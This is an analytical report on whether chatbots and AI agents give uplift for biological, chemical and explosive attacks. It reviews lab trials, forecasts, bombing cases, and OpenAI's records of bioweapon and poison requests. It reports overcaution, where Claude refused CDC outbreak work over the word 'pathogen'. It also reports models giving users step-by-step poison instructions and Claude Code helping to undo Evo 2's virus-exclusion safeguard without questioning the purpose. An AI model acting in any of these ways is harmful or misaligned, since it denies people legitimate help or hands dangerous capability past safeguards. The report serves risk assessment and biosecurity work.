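Models alone often scored higher than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, which means many participants would have done better by copying a good model's answer. Participants also struggled to tell when an answer was right, and those with models were correct only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

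Novices with AI assistance beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, which could explain part of the lead.

Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the work a model could have saved. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information. The task is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

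Only ten people, all from non-science backgrounds, completed the six written tests. They alternated between working with and without models, which controls for differences in their ability, but ten people are too few to show how much uplift varies across the population. The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and typically did one programming task each.

About 90% of participants with access to models gave no indication that safeguards had been difficult to overcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's account of its own open-weight model, notes that the virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Many of the test's questions would therefore have been unlikely to trigger refusals.

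### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners do practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were recruited for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together represent how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, they worked with a virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

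The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to work out which equipment to use and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with firewalls blocking language models. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course on using models. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

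The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The results for individual tasks were a little more favourable to the models, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

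| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. The difference in how many people succeeded at growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and the model group also completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates was significant, with 80% of the model group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group. But leaving out people who dropped out can mislead, since having a model might affect who stays.

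Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. Models seem to have helped people get started and get further, even though they didn't help more people finish.

### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people finished in total, so a little luck could have changed the result. If two more people had finished with models and two fewer without, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to about 2, and the trial would have appeared to show that models double a beginner's chances of finishing.

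Hong and colleagues calculated that if models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only 36% of the time. Even if models tripled the odds, it would miss the effect about one time in four. The researchers had expected completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which 150 people would have been enough.

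The trial rules out a very large effect. If models had given each participant a 27% chance of finishing, about 21 of the 77 would be expected to finish. The probability that four or fewer would do so is less than one in a million.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is in that range and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1.

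The estimate for finishing all three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Fewer people finished with models, but the estimate is above 1 because the calculation also uses the model group's better results on individual tasks. Multiplying the internet-only completion rate of 6.6% by the interval gives a range of about 5% to 15%, so the data fit both no uplift and a doubling of the completion rate. The researchers added this analysis after the low completion rates had weakened their main comparison, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

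An average can also hide a larger benefit for a few people. If success on each core task were independent, the rates in the table would lead us to expect only 1% or 2% of participants to finish all three. Between 5% and 7% did, which suggests that success was concentrated among the same few people, partly because they had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce the virus. These unusually able beginners matter most for misuse. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more than others and found none, but they had enough successes to check this only for growing cells.

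### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts how many novices would finish the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With models |
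|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the beginners most, perhaps because work they do routinely looks easier to them than it is. But they expected the smallest relative gain from models. Their two medians differ by a factor of 1.3, close to the trial's later pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of two. The groups were small, so this ranking may not hold in another trial.

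Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they knew the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 30 didn't change their estimate.

The forecasters then imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices with models finished, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain.

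### Tacit knowledge and plain mistakes

The usual explanation for the weak laboratory results is that beginners lack tacit knowledge. They can read that cells should look healthy without knowing what healthy cells look like. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique helped in a way that reading about it did not.

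Tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole pattern. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn the skills from a mentor. But over half of the internet-only group managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task.

Models helped least with assembling DNA, which depends more on knowledge people can write down. Participants had to choose the right fragments and materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

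Developers can correct mistakes like these more easily than they can teach someone through a chat window to handle cells. In Reflection AI's tests, 11 of 13 open-weight models solved all ten problems in a DNA design exercise at least once in three attempts. The models used software tools themselves instead of guiding a beginner, so their scores don't predict how a novice would do. Still, people repeating the laboratory trial today might get past a step that stopped many participants in 2025.

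The participants may not have made full use of the models. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But those who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

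### Testing without safety classifiers

Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the developers' safety classifiers. The models may still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the laboratory work was harmless and gave them little to refuse. The trial therefore approximates the uplift someone would get after finding a universal jailbreak that always worked and had no drawbacks.

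A real attacker would have to find or buy a jailbreak, might lose an account, and could get less accurate answers because of the jailbreak tax. So with the same models and skill, that person should do no better than the trial's participants. The comparison stops being useful once better models appear or people build tools that make the old ones easier to use.

The researchers also spared participants some of the hardest parts of a real project. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. A model might help with those parts too, for example by suggesting suppliers, so leaving them out could understate both the difficulty of a real project and the uplift from using a model.

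### Smaller and less detailed laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, with no laboratory experience, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five using only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the model group would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

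Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three of five, but it reports only one person succeeding on the first attempt and one more on the second.

The pilot is more useful for showing how models fail in a laboratory. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based model used in the study did not have this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

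The UK AI Security Institute reports stronger effects. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for laboratory work with viruses, compared with a group using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute doesn't give the underlying success rates, so the practical effect is hard to judge. The same odds ratio would fit a rise from 5% to 20%, or from 50% to 82%.

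The institute also states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It does not report how many succeeded or how novices did without a model. Persistence could explain the link between use and success, since people who keep working at an experiment both ask more questions and have more chances to get it right.

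### Novices or experts

Most trials recruit beginners because there are so many of them, but people with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may depend on how much users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Trained biologists ask better questions and already have the practical skills that most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked.

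Concentrating on novices, on the grounds that experts need less help and are far fewer, could miss the group in which a model adds the most successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model triples the chance of success for 10,000 novices, from 0.01% to 0.03%, and only doubles it for 100 experts, from 5% to 10%. On average, it adds two successes among the novices and five among the experts.

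The evidence on experts comes mostly from developers and covers only written work. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts seemed to gain more than students. In a study by Anthropic, people with doctorates who planned the reconstruction of a virus scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial for its Claude Mythos Preview model with 33 biologists. Plans by those with models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those without, a statistically significant difference. No plan was judged fully workable.

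In 2025, Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who had tested public chatbots, ran a small study in which biologists assessed an unfamiliar hazard. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, apparently because the models gave them false information, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Whether models help experts carry out dangerous laboratory work is a bigger gap in the evidence. A co-author of Hong and colleagues' trial argued in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run because teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

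### Four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 study shows that results in biology don't necessarily apply to other weapons. It involved 527 non-experts and a model Amazon had not yet released. Each participant received a fictional scenario, such as a lone attacker with $7,500, and planned an attack on paper.

One group planned with the internet alone and a second planned with the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model rated each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

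The researchers set a strict test for "material uplift". The model had to improve both new and revised plans on at least one measure. Each improvement had to equal at least 10% of the rating scale and be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. Only plans for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, met this standard. The finding for the other three is therefore "no material uplift", which does not rule out smaller effects.

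Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the assisted chemical plans, compared with 19% of the biological ones, but they found no material uplift for the chemical plans. A model can explain a subject extremely well and still add little if people with a search engine can produce plans of similar quality.

The trial had no comparison group that spent a second day revising plans without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time. The expert ratings are also predictions, since nobody carried out the plans. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model and reports that it no longer provided material uplift in a repeat of the tests.

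### Why the trials disagree

Zhang and colleagues found a large gain, while Hong and colleagues found no significant one, which is the most striking contrast among the trials. The age of the models can't explain it, because participants in both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The participants' backgrounds don't explain it either. Half of the people in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came from biological fields, while none of the ten who took Zhang and colleagues' written tests came from science.

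The main difference is what the participants had to do. A person answering a question can benefit from a model's knowledge immediately, but a person in a laboratory has to turn the advice into a long series of physical actions, any of which can go wrong. The UK institute's protocol study fits this explanation, since it also found a large effect on written work.

The trials also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Zhang and colleagues had many answers from each person who took their written tests, while Hong and colleagues' main comparison depended on nine completions. The two findings are compatible, because models may help a great deal with planning and moderately with practical work, and the laboratory trial would probably have missed a moderate effect.

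The quality of the models matters too. The 2024 studies found no significant benefit even for planning, whereas several later ones did. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had no model released after August 2025, and they had the newest of their models only for the last part of the trial. According to METR, developers released four leading models while the trial ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. It puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

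Beginners can still fail with newer models, however. For its November 2026 report, Reflection AI gave 20 people without science backgrounds five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used its own Beam model and half used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Yet on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam had answered 61% of questions correctly, about twice the median expert's score.

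Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its trial can't show that, because it had no internet-only group. Refusals may also have lowered the scores, and one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. This outlier shouldn't be dismissed when comparing averages, because the trial was meant to help rule out a single capable attacker.

### How far the results apply to explosives

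The results on written work probably carry over best to bombs. A model that helps beginners find and organise biological information could plausibly do the same for explosives, and GAO's testers believed one had done so for them. But the effect could differ greatly in size. Gupta and colleagues found that it varied even among the four kinds of weapon they studied, and people planning a bomb may find more of what they need on the web.

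The laboratory results are a poorer guide to bomb-making, which has no close equivalent to growing cells or assembling DNA. Making a simple device may also take fewer difficult steps than making a virus. If more people can succeed without a model, the success rate with one can't be as many times higher, though the difference in percentage points could still be substantial. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could throw away a failed experiment and start again, but someone who makes a mistake with explosives may be injured or killed.

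Researchers can't ethically ask beginners to build bombs, but they could repeat GAO's planning experiment and add a control group that uses the internet without a chatbot. Bomb disposal specialists would then grade the plans without knowing who had used a chatbot. This would test whether the chatbots save weeks of work.

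## Real attacks, real users and the older manuals

Volunteers in controlled trials don't want to hurt anyone, so evidence about people who might comes from police, prosecutors and the companies that keep records of what their users ask. It is patchier than evidence from the trials, and hard to interpret without knowing what attackers could learn before chatbots existed.

### Bomb manuals before chatbots

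Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Congress later ordered a study of how easily the public could get such material and how often criminals used it. The US Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily find them. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject. The FBI's explosives unit had collected 48 underground ones, all easy to buy, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Manuals written for soldiers, farmers and engineers contained equally useful information. One bombing suspect in Kansas admitted copying a device from a popular magazine's account of a murder.

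The department found it much harder to establish what difference the manuals made. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet, about three cases a year. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted it had "no empirical data" on how much of the rise, if any, was due to manuals. It treated owning a manual as strong circumstantial evidence of having used it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the manual helped, because someone who wants to build a bomb is likely to own a book about bombs either way.

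Following the instructions could also injure people. In August 1996 one internet user complained of nearly losing both arms after trying a recipe posted online. The same month, two children in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, burned themselves badly while following instructions from the internet. The department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to detonate a nuclear device. Around half came with sketches or details from public sources, including thrillers, but the department knew of nobody who had built a working device from published information.

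In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) offers an explanation for this gap between having instructions and being able to use them. He uses the Greek word *techne* for abstract technical knowledge, which a manual can contain, and *mētis* for practical knowledge that comes from experience, much like tacit knowledge. Kenney concluded that the internet let Islamist militants share plenty of *techne* but was not particularly useful for passing on *mētis*. He thought this was one likely reason they hadn't used the internet more for training.

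Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, but a beginner may not know which details to describe. The novices' preference for YouTube in Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that online video has also changed how beginners learn since Kenney wrote.

The 1997 study helped supporters of a new criminal law get it through Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to teach bomb-making with the intention that someone use the lesson for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the pupil intends to. Selling a manual to strangers doesn't usually meet that test, and a company whose chatbot answers a stranger's question probably wouldn't either. The manuals therefore remained available, and an attacker who uses a chatbot today could have used them instead.

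### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The day before he rented the truck, he asked how to acquire and use explosive materials, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

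The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that it designs its tools to refuse harmful instructions and that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already public. Both statements appear in WebJosh's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, a repost of an Associated Press story.

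The police account doesn't mention a jailbreak, and asking about fireworks law doesn't require one. Nothing suggests that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT. A search engine could have answered the questions that police described, and Livelsberger was a US Army special forces soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. McMahill's claim that ChatGPT helped build the device goes beyond what those questions support.

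The explosion did virtually no damage to the hotel, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT's advice was poor. Livelsberger described it in his notes as a stunt meant to be a "wake up call", so he may not have been trying to cause as much harm as possible.

### The Palm Springs bombing

In May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed one person and damaged buildings on several blocks, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). Investigators alleged that someone had used an AI chatbot to research explosives beforehand.

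News reports differ on who made the chatbot search. Fox News attributed it to the man charged with supplying the bomber. The Los Angeles Times (2025), citing the federal complaint, described research by the bomber three days before the alleged supplier came to stay with him.

Prosecutors charged another man with helping the bomber. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* alleges that he shipped and paid for large quantities of a chemical used to make explosives. Prosecutors also alleged that the two men spent about two weeks running experiments together in the bomber's garage, where the FBI later found laboratory equipment.

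If the allegations are right, the bomber had materials, a partner and time to practise, none of which written instructions can supply. The chatbot may still have corrected a mistake that would have ruined the bomb, but we can't tell without the transcript. The published allegations don't describe a jailbreak.

### Newer and less documented cases

Even less is known about two other cases. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that AI had been used in the possible planning. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the terrorism research centre ICCT, notes that the details remain secret. In November, Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reported that police had raided the flat of a "doomsday prepper" and evacuated 80 properties. These cases could matter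 more than the earlier ones if the suspects had no relevant training, but too little is public to tell.

Inc. relays a report that Indian police arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to use a toxin in major cities and recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. His medical training may also have mattered, since doctors already know a good deal about how substances affect the body.

Members of Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in Nigeria, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in a successful attack. Pearl (2026) points out in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the riders also needed a lot of practice, and that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped as much.

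Public accounts of the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks don't mention jailbreaks, but a study cited in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* found that terrorist groups use every major chatbot, with jailbreaks if they need them.

### OpenAI's record of dangerous requests

Most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous never appear in a court case, but the company can see their requests. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons.

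ChatGPT gave some of these users step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. No US law required it to, as CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) explains. OpenAI responded that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers requests to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger.

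The word "hundreds" is hard to interpret because it leaves out anyone whose requests went unnoticed and probably includes people who were curious or testing the chatbot. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the Journal's story, describes a more alarming exchange in which a user obtained detailed guidance on making a toxin and then expressed a wish to kill their parents.

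Some users got round the restrictions with inventive requests, but the public accounts don't include how many needed to. This matters for defenders because if ChatGPT gave dangerous instructions in reply to a plainly worded question, its safeguards failed against people with no knowledge of jailbreaking.

The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

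That concern has some basis. Digi.no reports that earlier in 2026, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried to use Anthropic's Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, but it refused questions containing the word "pathogen". A safeguard that blocks a health agency's work during an outbreak could itself lead to deaths.

### Deciding when to tell the police

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a Canadian user's account for possible misuse related to violence. The company banned the account without informing the police. Canadian police alleged that about eight months later the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case shows the limits of monitoring accounts, but because it was a shooting, it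 doesn't bear on whether chatbots help people make bombs.

OpenAI said the messages hadn't met its threshold for a referral because they contained no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm. Its monitoring had flagged someone later accused of mass murder, but the ban didn't keep that person off ChatGPT. The suspect later opened a second account, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

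A lower threshold would have drawbacks too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of the users are planning an attack. Reporting everyone would leave the police to investigate 9,995 people who are planning nothing, many of them novelists or distressed teenagers. Reporting only the 100 who describe a specific plan would be far more manageable but would miss any attacker who kept the plan vague.

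US politicians have proposed making some reports compulsory. Digi.no describes a bill from May 2026 that would require AI companies to tell the government about evidence of dangerous threats. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, according to CybersecAsia. Either bill could produce better evidence than leaks to newspapers if the government published at least the totals.

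### Why case reports are hard to learn from

A case report has no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots make bombings more likely. If half of all adults used chatbots and chatbots had no effect on bombings, about half of all bombers would still leave a chat history, assuming they resembled other adults. The number of bombings "involving AI" would also rise as more people used chatbots. The Justice Department had a similar problem in 1997, when manuals and bombings had both become more common and nobody could tell whether one had caused the other.

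The public also gets only selected details of these cases. Police may release the topic of a question but not the answer, as they mostly did in the Las Vegas case, which makes it hard for outsiders to check OpenAI's statement that its answers contained only public information. An attacker's use of ChatGPT is also more newsworthy now than the use of a library book, so chatbots may seem more important than the other sources the attacker consulted.

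Case reports can make refusals look useless because they leave out the people whom refusals turned away. If refusals turned away 900 of 1,000 would-be bombers and the other 100 got help, news reports could cover only those among the 100 whom the police identified. Case reports can also understate the danger, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with any company, and investigators may never find the conversations.

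Chat histories could still become much better evidence than manuals ever were. A transcript shows each question, when the person asked it and how the model answered, whereas owning a manual doesn't show which pages someone read. Specialists could check whether an answer corrected a mistake and how easily the person could have found the same information with a search engine. They have had little chance to do so because companies and police have so far rarely released full transcripts.

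### A faster search engine or a shorter path

Experts disagree about what these cases mean. After the Las Vegas attack, the experts the Las Vegas Review-Journal consulted were divided over whether ChatGPT's role in the planning was cause for concern.

One view is that chatbots have mostly replaced search engines, so attackers ask them about explosives just as other people ask about recipes or tax, and would otherwise have looked elsewhere. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, but warns that the technology is advancing. GNET reports that developers also say the biological answers experts obtained in tests don't "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person can do.

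The other view is that chatbots help people who would otherwise have given up, by sorting through the sources and explaining the result at their level. The employees who compared ChatGPT's instructions to high school biology described this kind of help, and GAO's auditors worried about it too.

If chatbots have only replaced search engines, attackers who use them should have much the same skills and accomplices as earlier attackers. If chatbots shorten the path to an attack, more attackers should turn out to be untrained people working alone, and less time should pass between their first question and the attack.

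The best-documented cases involving explosives fit the search-engine view better. Livelsberger had years of military experience, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly had a partner who supplied him. But these are only two cases, both from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

The evidence against the other view is weaker for poisons. Many poisonings may need less practical skill than growing a virus, so clear instructions could supply more of what a beginner lacks. OpenAI's records show that ordinary users received such instructions, but the public doesn't know how skilled those users were, whether any of them tried to follow the instructions, or what they would have found without ChatGPT.

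## The argument that acting models raise the risk

Matthew Livelsberger could ask ChatGPT about explosives, but he still had to rent the truck, gather the materials and build the device himself. An agent can do some of that kind of work for its user and keep trying after a failure, and the user can run as many copies at once as they can pay for.

### Skilled labour as the limit

The worry is older than chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that online criminals had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. Generic phishing emails rarely work but are profitable because they are so cheap to send. Tailored emails work better, but someone has to choose each victim, research their friends and colleagues, and write something plausible.

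The 2018 report predicted that AI would ease this trade-off because it is often "efficient" (faster or cheaper than a person at a given task) and "scalable" (able to do the task many more times with more computing power or more copies). More people would then be able to carry out familiar attacks, attack more often, and choose victims who had not been worth the effort before.

In a December 2022 essay, Scott Alexander was troubled that people could still get ChatGPT to write offensive things after OpenAI had worked hard to prevent it. The outputs did little harm in themselves, but they suggested that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their own models. Companies might fix each embarrassing failure while also building more powerful systems. A company that can't reliably control what a model writes has little reason to assume it can control a later model's actions.

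By 2024 the argument was specifically about agents. *Personhood credentials* (2024) pointed out that scams that depend on slowly winning someone's trust take people a lot of effort. Agents may be more patient and better at running many such scams at once.

### A chain of stages

If an online crime has five stages that must all succeed, and an unaided person has an independent 50% chance at each, the whole attempt has about a 3% chance of success (0.5⁵).

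Good advice might raise the success rate of one stage to 90%. The overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An agent that carries out four of the stages, each with a 90% success rate, raises the overall chance to 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 33%.

The agent also saves time. Suppose each of the five stages takes a person one day. In 100 days, someone working alone can make 20 attempts, but someone who does only the fifth stage can make 100 if copies of the agent do the rest.

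| | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts in 100 days | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.1% | 20 | 0.6 |
| With advice | 5.6% | 20 | 1.1 |
| With an agent | 32.8% | 100 | 32.8 |

Advice nearly doubles the number of successes, while the agent multiplies it by about 50. If the agent could also do the fifth stage, the person's time would no longer limit the number of attempts.

These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real crime. The gap between advice and action comes from assuming that advice improves one stage and an agent improves four. Advice that raised four stages to 90% would be as useful per attempt as the agent. There is some reason to expect advice to do less, because it only helps where a person lacks knowledge, and people also fail because they lack skill or time, or give up.

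An agent no more skilled than its user could still raise its chance of success by repeating a failed stage. Three independent tries at 50% each give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, as long as a failure doesn't alert the victim or end the attempt.

The result also depends on the assumption that the stages are independent. If half of all attackers could complete every stage and the other half could complete none, each stage would still have a 50% success rate, but half of all attacks would succeed instead of 3%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by estimating the chance of success at each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before. It then multiplies the chance of overall success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage done by each successful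 attack.

They built nine such models of cybercrime. In seven, the best AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the AI systems reduced it, partly because the estimates assumed that unreliable tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models.

Murray and colleagues also rightly call their numbers illustrative. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models role-playing as experts supplied the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans estimated a far larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

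### Harm that nobody intended

The chain describes users who get more help and make more attempts. Acting models also make a different kind of harm possible, one that no user intends. If a chatbot suggests a command that would delete a company's records, nothing happens until somebody runs it, whereas an agent may run it immediately.

The number of such accidents depends on how much ordinary work people give to agents. If people assigned them 100 million tasks a day, and one in ten million caused serious damage, there would be ten accidents a day. Refusal training would prevent few of them, because nobody would have asked for anything prohibited.

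In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss harm without a malicious user and consider catastrophic versions of it speculative. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and so ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good reason to expect companies to catch frequent, obvious failures, but a trial period would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million tasks.

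### A book cannot act

The objection that dangerous information is already in textbooks is weaker when the model is an agent. A library could hold full instructions for all five stages of the imaginary crime, but a reader would still have to carry them out. An agent could carry them out for the reader, even if it knew nothing beyond those books.

A fairer comparison is with the help criminals could already get. They could hire accomplices, who want money and sometimes talk to the police, or they could use ordinary software. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone can download these tools for free.

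Marginal risk is therefore still the right measure, but the baseline has to include both books and tools that act. An agent's main advantage over those tools is that it can choose between them, interpret unexpected results and connect one stage to the next, all of which used to require a person.

### Coding agents and biology

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, applies the argument to biology. It focuses on specialised AI models that learn from biological data such as DNA sequences. A coding agent could operate one of these models for someone who lacks the expertise, retrain it to undo a safeguard, or help build a new model.

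They tested the retraining on Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would work poorly with them. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to retrain the model on human viruses. The retraining took one weekend and cost about $760. Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks to do something similar.

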